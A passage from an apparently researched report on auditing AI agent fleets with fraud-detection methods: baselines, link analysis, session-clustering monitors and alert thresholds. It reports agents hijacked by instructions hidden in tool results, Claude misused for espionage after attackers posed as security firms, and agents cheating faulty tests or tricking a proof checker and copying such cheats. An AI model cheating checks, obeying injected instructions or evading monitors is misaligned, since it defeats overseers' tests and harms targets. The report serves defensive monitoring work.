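With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. It would still be about 20 with 10,000 agents, because it can't exceed 1/ρ.

Suppose the number of outside calls per agent has a standard deviation of 2, and one day the fleet's average is 0.3 above its usual level. If the agents were independent, the standard error would be 0.063, and the rise, at nearly five standard errors, would look like an emergency. With a correlation of 0.05 between agents, the standard error is 0.45, so the rise is an ordinary fluctuation.

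The 0.05 is only an example, and no published study appears to have measured this correlation in a fleet of agents. An auditor can estimate it from past data. If the standard deviation of the daily average across 1,000 agents is about seven times what it would be if the agents were independent, the correlation is about 0.05. An even simpler method is to judge each day's average against the past variation of that average, which doesn't require assuming independence.

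Comparing each agent with its peers removes the variation they share. If a slow website adds two calls to every agent's tasks, the fleet's average rises, but the increase cancels out when the auditor subtracts the group's median. The more of the variation comes from shared causes, the more this subtraction helps the auditor spot an agent with a problem of its own.

### Error rates of behavioral baselines for agents

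Researchers have tested several detectors that learn what normal agent behavior looks like, but none of the tests described here compares agents with a peer group. The closest test is in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), which trained detectors on AgentDrift, 12,536 artificial agent runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, some hijacked by instructions hidden in the results of tool calls. One detector used only ten behavioral features, such as run length and tool variety, much like those an auditor might choose. Two others added information about which tools the agent called.

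| Features | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of runs are hijacked | False-positive rate if every tool name is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 28.4% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 65.7% |
| Behavior and order of tools | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 73.7% |

In 1,000 runs with 20 hijackings, the behavior-only detector would raise about 294 alerts, 16 of them correct. Peer comparison could do better on an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, because it can average over many sessions, but it could also do worse, because it has no labeled attacks to learn from, as these detectors did. Much of the behavioral signal came from the length of the tools' replies, which Abbasi and colleagues attribute to how the artificial data were generated.

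The last column matters for any baseline that includes tool names. When a company gives its agents new tools, the auditor should expect many false alarms until the baseline includes enough normal work with those tools. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on a second set of agent runs, so a company would need to test a detector on its own fleet.

Other studies report very different error rates. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combined rolling baselines with the Mahalanobis distance. In simulations where agents drifted from their goals, false positives fell from 4.5% with fixed limits to 0.9%, and average detection time fell from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds. Across all the types of problem tested, the false-positive rate was 7.5% when the detector was set to catch 95% of problems. Shukla, an independent researcher,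 also used 8,400 events from a real office assistant but gives no separate results for them, so these figures are weak evidence about live fleets.

At the other extreme, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 artificial records and flagged 66.7% of harmless ones. It also cites an F1 score above 94% for *TraceAegis* (2025), which checks each run against patterns learned from earlier runs. But according to Abbasi and colleagues, about half of the runs in that test were attacks. If precision and recall were both 94%, the false-positive rate would be about 6%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, fewer than a quarter of the alerts would be correct in a fleet where 2% of runs were harmful.

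## Linking accounts and agents that act together

Link analysis connects entities through shared identifiers, transfers or similar content. Fraud investigators use it to look for groups that peer comparison misses because each member behaves normally, such as six accounts that one person uses to copy a customer database.

### Building the graph

The auditor first builds a graph of the fleet. Its nodes are accounts, agents, payment cards, addresses, credentials such as passwords and access keys, and the outside destinations to which agents send data. The links between nodes come from the ledger and billing records.

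| Link | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared use | An account and an identifier it uses | Two accounts pay with the same card |
| Delegation | An agent and the agent that gave it work | A planning agent asks a coding agent for a script |
| Transfer | A sender and a receiver of money or data | An agent uploads a file to an outside server |

Linking each account to its card takes fewer links than linking every pair of accounts that share a card. Five accounts with one card need five links instead of ten, and 50,000 accounts behind one network address need 50,000 links instead of about 1.25 billion.

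Every link also needs a date, because an internet provider may give the same network address to one household in March and to an unrelated one in April.

### Weighting links by rarity

A shared payment card is much better evidence than a shared network address, because a large company may send all its employees' traffic through one gateway. The auditor can allow for this by scoring each identifier by its rarity:

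score = log10(total number of accounts / number of accounts that use the identifier)

Search engines have long used a similar formula to give rare words more weight than common ones. The table shows the formula applied to a hypothetical example with 1,000,000 accounts.

| Shared identifier | Accounts that use it | Score | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 5 | 5.3 | A family or a small firm |
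| Access key | 20 | 4.7 | A team with one login |
| Upload destination | 2,000 | 2.7 | A popular storage service |
| Network address | 50,000 | 1.3 | A company gateway |

Without weights, the gateway would put unrelated accounts in one group. Suppose two separate fraud rings have 40 and 25 accounts, each ring uses its own card, and one member of each ring works at the company with the gateway. An auditor who groups all connected accounts gets a group of 50,063, of which the 65 fraudulent accounts make up 0.13%. If the auditor ignores identifiers that score below 3, meaning those with more than 1,000 users, the gateway no longer connects any accounts and the two rings appear separately.

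But a strict cutoff also discards weak links that would be convincing together. Two accounts that share both the upload destination and the network address in the table have a combined score of 4.0. If the identifiers are independent, only about one account in 10,000 would have both by chance.

Adding scores is misleading when the identifiers have a common origin. The 300 employees of one firm might share a network address, an email domain and a storage server. Each identifier scores 3.5, for a total of 10.6, but all three show only that these people have the same employer. The auditor should count only the highest score from such a set.

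Rare identifiers can also mislead. If a thief opens an account with a stolen card, the card links the thief to the victim. An auditor therefore shouldn't suspend a whole group because one member broke the rules.

### Fan-in, fan-out, chains and cycles

Investigators look at how money moves within a group of linked accounts. Four patterns are especially common in fraud, and each has a counterpart in how agents pass work to each other.

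| Shape | Possible meaning with money | Possible meaning with work |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in: many senders, one receiver | One account collects money from many victims | Agents of unrelated customers send data to one server |
| Fan-out: one sender, many receivers | Someone splits a sum among helpers | One agent divides a task among many others |
| Chain: each receiver passes it on | Layering | Agents hand on a task until the last one no longer has its purpose |
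| Cycle: it returns to the start | Money comes back to its owner disguised as income | An agent's request for approval goes through two others and comes back to the agent itself |

All four shapes also occur in honest business. A payroll is a fan-out, and customers' payments to an online shop are a fan-in. Innocent examples are even more common among agents, since companies build fleets to divide work and combine the results. A shape is therefore useful mainly when it differs from what similar agents do, or when it connects customers who have no reason to work together.

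The order and size of transfers help narrow the search. If B paid C on Monday and received money from A on Tuesday, A's money wasn't part of that payment to C. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a detector for mule accounts, which move stolen money for somebody else. The detector uses a pass-through ratio, which is the amount an account sends in 48 hours divided by the amount it receives. An account that gets $2,000 from each of three strangers and sends on $5,700 has a ratio of 0.95. The detector gives its highest score to accounts with at least three recent senders and a ratio between 0.85 and 1.05.

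This ratio doesn't work for data, because an agent that sends a file to ten others still has the file. Its output can be ten times its input without any wrongdoing. An auditor could instead count the distinct records an agent received and measure what share of them it passed on, and how quickly.

### Results from money-laundering detectors

Walusimbi and Ssentongo tested their detector on 237,669 synthetic transactions. The detector combines a model of each account's history with spending limits and graph features such as fan-in. The table compares its F1 scores with those of fixed rules.

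| Pattern | Fixed rules | Full detector |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 26.3% | 57.0% |
| Mule accounts | 40.6% | 42.7% |
| Layering | 4.1% | 13.1% |

Even the full detector did badly on layering, the pattern that depends most on links. A 48-hour window is also too short for slow chains, such as those in *AMLNet*, where simulated launderers take one to two weeks to pass money through their layers.

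*AMLNet* also includes a detector, which reached a precision of 84% and a recall of 97% on the program's own synthetic data, where about 0.16% of transactions were laundering. The detector uses amounts and timing as well as network features, so these figures don't show how much the links contributed. The same team designed both the laundering patterns and the detector.

*TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) provides a better test of whether graphs help by comparing many detectors on the same five data sets. Graph neural networks describe each account partly by the features of the accounts it deals with. The TRACK method instead examines each transaction separately, along with the history of both accounts, and then combines the strongest signals. Another method, XGBoost, used only summary figures for each account.

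The table shows average precision, which averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall. A random ranking would score about the base rate, which was 1.3% for the interbank data.

| Data | Type | TRACK | Best graph neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld | Synthetic | 46.7% | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| AMLNet | Synthetic | 92.9% | 76.1% | 69.9% |
| AMLSim | Synthetic | 99.8% | 75.1% | 83.9% |
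| Elliptic++ | Real Bitcoin transfers | 43.3% | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| HOFINET | Real interbank transfers | 67.2% | 61.5% | 64.8% |

All the detectors in the table learned from the same account labels. On the interbank data, XGBoost beat every graph neural network, so a complicated graph model isn't always worth using. TRACK's lead on that data made no practical difference when the number of alerts was limited. Its top 1,000 alerts included 27.1% of the suspicious cases, compared with 27.6% for the best other method. That is about 738 correct alerts out of 1,000. Scores on synthetic data vary too widely to be a good guide to performance at a real bank.

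Links may still help find coordinated agents despite these results. Lim and colleagues counted an account as suspicious if at least one of its transactions had been flagged, which suits a method that looks for single suspicious transactions. They acknowledge that their test leaves out cases that are suspicious only as part of a wider pattern. Harm spread over a fleet often shows up only in such a pattern.

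### Grouping sessions by what they contain

Sometimes the graph lacks its most important node, the model that supervises the agents. In the test attack by Brown and colleagues, the monitor covered the agents that carried out the parts of a hacking task, but not their supervisor. If each agent had used a different account and card, a graph of identifiers and transfers would not have linked them.

Brown and colleagues therefore link sessions by similar content. Theirs is the closest test of link analysis on AI agents so far. The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

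1. A language model reads the session and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the text to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing group. The session joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if no group is close enough.
4. Each group keeps a list of its suspicious sessions, without duplicates. A closer review follows if the new request is suspicious enough, or if several moderate scores in the group add up to more than a set limit.
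5. In that review, a language model reads the new request together with the group's most suspicious sessions, and allows or refuses it.

Brown and colleagues instruct the reviewing model to treat offensive steps that recur across sessions as stronger evidence than steps repeated within one session. Comparing a request with a few group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session. Few requests needed the closer review, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

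Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding attacks among harmless records of coding and web agents. They compared it with a standard monitor that judged each session alone. Both monitors used the language model gpt-4.1-mini.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Each session alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
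| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Each session alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Each session alone, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, linking sessions caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns than the standard monitor at the same false-positive rate. It also wrongly refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations when set to catch 85% of campaigns. Brown and colleagues conclude that the advantage was larger at 10 to 1, but the table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap at that ratio was between 6 and 12 points and the false-positive rates differ.

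The standard monitor also did much better in this test than in the team's comparison of attack methods, where it caught about 20% of distributed attacks. The two tests may have counted detections differently. In this one, a campaign could count as caught even if the attacker had already finished most of the work.

Linking sessions also stopped attacks sooner. In the slowest detections at 100 to 1, attackers took about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under the standard monitor. But the 25-step result comes from the setting with a 4.30% false-positive rate. Even at 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations.

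The traffic was simulated, and all the attacks were hacking exercises. Brown and colleagues revised the monitor after people spent two months trying to evade it, but they say the monitor doesn't solve the problem. It works when the pieces of an attack resemble each other. If one account asks for a network map and another for a translation of a stolen document, the two requests may end up in different groups. Similar content can also be innocent. Two hundred students doing the same security exercise would form a group even though they don't work for the same person.

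Shared identifiers and similar content therefore complement each other. An auditor could ask for a closer review of moderately similar sessions if their accounts also shared a card. The auditor could require stronger evidence of harm for groups that have similar content but no rare identifier in common.

### Coordinated accounts that developers have found

Developers' own reports describe real cases but rarely include enough detail to measure how well the methods work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives more detail on the attack on thirty targets. Anthropic attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of intrusions succeeded. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly to approve important decisions.

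Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the accounts. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, faster than any human could, so an auditor might also have noticed it by comparing request rates.

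The clearest description of links between accounts comes from a report on campaigns to copy models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms restrict using Claude's outputs to build competing ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

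| Developer accused | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many customers try a new model on release day, so a quick switch alone would be weak evidence that accounts are linked. The evidence is stronger if hundreds of accounts switch together and send variations of the same prompt. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it is accusing competitors and doesn't publish the underlying records or the number of accounts it linked by mistake.

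Resellers make it harder to tell who is behind an account. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Shared infrastructure would link all these accounts to the reseller, but to find out which buyer wanted to copy the model, the auditor would have to separate the traffic by content or timing.

A single provider may also see only part of the network. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarizes a US government advisory that describes requests spread across developers' own services, cloud providers, resellers and many accounts. If a campaign used 300 accounts at each of four providers, no provider alone could find more than a quarter of them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers, which would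 help connect the parts of the network.

Campaigns of this kind continued during 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an effort to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. The first known activity was in early July. The only misuse case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models was a distillation case.

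Investigators can also use links outside the provider's own logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes two groups of X accounts that the company suspected of belonging to the same influence operation. Accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated person within a few hours. OpenAI then checked every other account that had quoted the post, and all of them appeared to be fake. As with weighting an identifier by its rarity, the coincidence would have been weak evidence if thousands of ordinary users had quoted the post.

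### Contagion or a common cause

Agents can also misbehave together without anyone coordinating them, either because they copy each other or because the same fault affects them all. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied copying among coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

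Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which every agent saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%.

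This looks like contagion, but a common cause can produce almost the same pattern. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and half of them receive a badly written new prompt. Agents with the new prompt cheat 40% of the time and the others 2% of the time, whatever their neighbors do. Each agent has six neighbors, all with the same prompt as itself. Even though nobody copies anybody, the auditor would find this:

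| | Agents | Cheaters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cheating neighbor | 534 | 192 | 36% |
| No cheating neighbor | 466 | 18 | 4% |

Agents with the new prompt are more likely both to cheat and to have neighbors that cheat, so across the whole fleet, agents with cheating neighbors cheat more often. This difference disappears when the auditor looks separately at the half of the fleet with the new prompt and the half without it. With the new prompt, 40% of agents cheat whether or not a neighbor does.

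Common causes probably explain some of the cheating in Vaid's networks too. In the first round after the planted agent cheated, 11% of the 191 other agents that were free to cheat did so, although at most six of the 191 (about 3%) had the planted agent as a neighbor. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none that started with an empty record. The choice of problem also mattered, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. If the 2% figure includes those agents, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from the problem rather than the neighbors.

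Vaid found stronger evidence of copying in experiments that changed only what agents saw of their teammates' work. When the shared record contained one cheat marked as accepted, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy the cheat in any of 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

The remedy depends on the cause. If agents are copying a cheat, the company can remove it from shared files or separate the agents. If the cause is a faulty test or prompt, new cheats will keep appearing until somebody fixes that test or prompt. Rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop copying. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

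To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor can compare agents that have the same model version, prompt and task, and check whether each agent saw a cheat before it cheated. Vaid's agents opened a file to read their teammates' work, so a ledger of their actions would show which agents opened it and when. Matching text is less reliable because agents that cheat may each write their own code, as they all did in one experiment. The most convincing test is to let a randomly chosen set of agents see each other's work for a few days, and then compare how often they and the other agents cheat.

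It is sometimes easy to trace how cheating could spread from one agent to others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. One agent found a way to trick the automatic checker, and the system added each accepted proof to the library. Other agents came across the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

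In another incident, misbehavior seemed to spread among agents through a shared message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read it may therefore have been more inclined to cheat from the start, and comparing them with agents that never found it would exaggerate the board's influence.

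## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Any of the tests described so far can produce mostly false alerts, because nearly all the accounts in a typical fleet are harmless. The number of false alerts depends partly on the threshold, the score at which a test raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful accounts but also flags more harmless ones.

### When one account in 10,000 is harmful

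Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are harmful. A test with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 80 harmful accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.8% of its alerts are correct. Reviewing all 10,079 alerts at 20 minutes each would take one person about 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

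precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When harm is this rare, improving recall raises precision very little. Catching all 100 harmful accounts would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 7.4%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the test could flag no more than one in 12,500 harmless accounts.

A second test can help a lot if it is independent, meaning that a harmless account flagged by the first test is no more likely than other harmless accounts to be flagged by the second, and the same is true of harmful accounts. If the second test has the same error rates and the auditor reviews only accounts that both tests flag, 64 harmful and 100 harmless accounts remain.

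Real tests are rarely independent, because the same innocent behavior can set off both. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless accounts belong to security testers, who attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Each test flags 40% of the testers and about 0.2% of other harmless accounts, which still comes to 1% overall. Then 16% of the testers, or 3,200 accounts, set off both tests.

| | Harmful accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
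|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Two independent tests | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| Two tests that both react to security testers | 64 | 3,204 | 2% |

An auditor can measure this overlap on accounts known to be harmless. Among 100,000 of them, two independent tests would both flag about ten. If both tests flag 300, the auditor should look for what those accounts have in common, and perhaps give them their own peer group. Tests that use different evidence, such as payment amounts and shared cards, are less likely to overlap.

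### What published error rates mean for a real fleet

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), by Alfano, Stein and colleagues, describes a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works, to detect hacking misuse. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, which are single requests, actions or explanations, and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. The false alarm rate was lower, at 0.56%, on 3,217 harmless sessions of ordinary coding. The table shows what these rates imply for precision.

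| Share of sessions that are harmful | Precision with 5.44% false positives | Precision with 0.56% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 25.9% | 77.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 1.6% |

The calculation assumes that every user has one session and that the error rates would be the same on live traffic. It also treats the share of harmful chunks caught as the share of harmful sessions caught. That probably understates recall a little, since a session with several harmful chunks gives the classifier several chances to catch it. But even perfect recall would only raise the 0.17% to 0.18%.

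The false-positive rate depends heavily on who the customers are. Alfano and colleagues also tested the classifier on 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity, and it flagged 5.73% of them, about ten times the earlier rate. A company that serves security firms should therefore expect many more false alarms than one that serves web designers.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. A language model used as a monitor flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 0.12%, which would be 12,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions. An auditor would need about 48,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms to show that a monitor flags fewer than one in 12,500.

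The monitor by Brown and colleagues links sessions across accounts. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, it would wrongly flag 147,000 of 10 million harmless conversations. Human reviewers would need 49,000 hours to check them at 20 minutes each.

### What happens to banks' alerts and reports

US banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Firms review alerts before filing these reports, so the reports represent only a small share of the alerts.

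The best count of alerts comes from an older survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. The participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median bank received inquiries from law enforcement about 4% of its reports. If that share held everywhere, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. That figure understates how useful the reports were, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

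FinCEN reports a much higher figure, but it is closer to recall than to precision because it is a share of investigations, not of reports. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the US tax agency's criminal investigators had at least one bank report about the main subject. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report. FinCEN also lists five FBI programs whose subjects appeared in a total of about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of those filed that year. Hundreds of other agencies can search the reports too, so the share that proved useful to somebody is higher, but nobody seems to know by how much.

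FinCEN also surveyed users of its database, and 91% of those who responded found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that officials' opinion of the data's value is weak evidence of how they use it.

Investigators use cash reports even less. GAO, the congressional auditor that found a 5.4% access rate, says financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. According to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), law enforcement accessed less than 3% of those reports in 2023, even counting agencies' own copies. But an unused cash report isn't a false alarm, because the $10,000 rule covers innocent transactions too.

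### Are 90 to 95% of alerts false?

People often repeat that 90 to 95% of banks' alerts are false. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, gives a wider range of about 70 to 95%, based on publications by the consulting firms PwC (in 2010), EY and Bain (both in 2018), and McKinsey (in 2020). Redhead also interviewed people in the field, who most often put the figure at 80 to 90%.

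This is weak evidence for an exact number. Consulting firms that advise banks have an interest in showing that monitoring needs improvement, and much of the data comes from the banks themselves. EY, for example, hosted a roundtable for the banks in its survey before interviewing them. The share of alerts that led to a report in that survey also ranged from 0.2% in capital markets to 14% in retail banking.

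A bigger problem is that banks count an alert as false if their own investigator dismisses it, and the investigator may be wrong. Banks can learn about fraud they missed because victims usually call them, but they get no such correction from successful money launderers. They also learn little from the reports they do file. The American Bankers Association complains that a bank typically hears nothing more after filing one.

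Banks also use "false-positive rate" differently, to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 100% minus precision. If a bank with a million customers flags 10,000 of them and dismisses 9,500 of the alerts, bankers would call this a false-positive rate of 95%. But if those dismissals are correct, the bank has flagged only about 1% of its harmless customers. The bankers' 95% is therefore not comparable with an AI monitor's 1.47%.

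Others apply the 90 to 95% figure to suspicious activity reports instead of alerts, because so few reports lead to an inquiry. But police may ignore a correct report because the sum is small or they are short of staff. The figure fairly describes the share of alerts that banks dismiss, though nobody has measured how many of the customers behind those alerts were innocent.

### Attempts to cut low-value reports

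Banks have had good reason to file too many suspicious activity reports. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told US senators in 2018 on behalf of large banks that examiners grade a bank on measures such as the numbers of alerts and reports, and don't consider whether the bank helped to catch anyone. The reports also take a long time to write. Banks in a survey described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* spent an average of 21.41 hours on each one, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98.

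US regulators have begun to change the incentives, for example through their October 2025 guidance on transactions just below $10,000. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every potentially illegal transaction. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules under which it would focus on "significant or systemic" failures (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). On 17 November, FinCEN also proposed changing the checks that banks make on their customers (FDIC, 2026).

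None of this directly changes which reports banks must file. The consulting firm K2 Integrity notes that the April proposal does not revise suspicious activity or cash reporting. Higher dollar limits would affect filings more directly. A FinCEN analysis cited by GAO found that doubling the limits for both would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. However, precision improves only if the transactions that drop out are less likely to be criminal than the rest, and people who split deposits choose small amounts on purpose.

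*The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, argues that regulators should accept that better monitoring will miss some things the old rules caught. It proposes judging new systems by their precision and recall, among other measures.

### Capacity or cost

The simplest way to set a threshold is by how many alerts the staff can review. Five reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on alerts, at 20 minutes per alert, can review 450 alerts a week. The auditor ranks the week's cases and sends the top 450 to the reviewers. But if the number of attacks doubles, the reviewers still see only 450 cases. According to Redhead, FinCEN has fined banks for capping alerts at what their investigators could handle, because the banks then missed activity they should have reported.

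The other approach is to compare the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose a review costs $20 and finding a harmful account prevents $10,000 of damage. A review is then worthwhile if the account has at least a 0.2% chance of being harmful. The test with 0.8% precision is well above that threshold. Reviewing its 10,079 alerts costs about $202,000 and prevents $800,000 of damage, even though more than 99% of them are false.

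That 0.8% is an average, though. Lowering the threshold adds alerts that are less likely to be correct, and the auditor should stop lowering it when the next alert has less than a 0.2% chance of being correct. This requires scores that correspond to real probabilities, which the auditor can check against past reviews.

Suspending an account without a review needs much stronger evidence. If a wrongful suspension costs the customer and the company $2,000 in total, suspending makes sense only when

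p × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $2,000,

where p is the probability that the account is harmful. That means p has to exceed one in six, or about 17%. The same alert can therefore justify a review without justifying a suspension.

### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who runs many significance tests needs to correct the threshold for the number of tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability that an ordinary agent would look at least this unusual by chance. If an auditor tests 10,000 ordinary agents and flags every p-value up to 0.05, the auditor will flag about 500 of them. If the auditor runs five different tests on each agent, the correction has to cover all 50,000 tests.

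The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real problems. Auditors who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged cases that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, named after two statisticians, does this in three steps:

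1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with k/m × q, where m is the number of tests and q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flag that case and every case ranked above it.

Here are five agents with q set at 5%.

| Rank | Agent | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
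|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B | 0.023 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | C | 0.027 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | D | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | E | 0.610 | 0.05 | No | No |

The procedure flags B even though B exceeds its limit, because C, further down the list, is within its limit. The auditor would flag A, B, C and D without a correction, and only A with the Bonferroni correction.

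The limits become much stricter in a large fleet. The agent with 14 payments just below $500, in the section on splitting, had a p-value of about 0.00008. Among 10,000 agents, the limit at rank 1 is 0.000005, so that p-value alone would not be enough to flag the agent. The auditor would flag it if at least 16 agents had p-values that small, since the limit at rank 16 is 0.00008.

The procedure works when the tests are independent, and under some kinds of positive correlation, but copies of one model can be related in more complicated ways. A version that allows for any relationship between the tests divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 2.3 for five tests, which would leave only A flagged, and about 9.8 for 10,000.

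The other weakness is that a small p-value shows only that an agent is unusual. With q at 5%, about 95% of the flagged agents should really differ from normal, but most of those could be harmless and have unusual customers, so an auditor still needs past reviews to estimate precision.

### Cheap screening before costly review

Much of the cost of monitoring comes from having a language model or a person read every session. A cheaper test can first select which sessions to read. This test can have a fairly high false-positive rate, since the next stage can correct its false alarms, but it needs high recall because nobody will read the sessions it drops. If it keeps 95% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones, the second stage has about a twentieth of the work but can catch at most 95% of the harmful sessions.

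Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a two-stage auditor for AI agents. Before an agent acts, simple rules check the action and what came before it. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending data out. If a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the agent's recent history and judges whether the action is harmful. The same model improved the rules and the audit instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms.

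The researchers first tested the auditor on recorded runs from a public set of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful and 68 harmless. They measured usage in tokens, or word fragments.

| Auditor | Recall | False-positive rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action audited | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Improved rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

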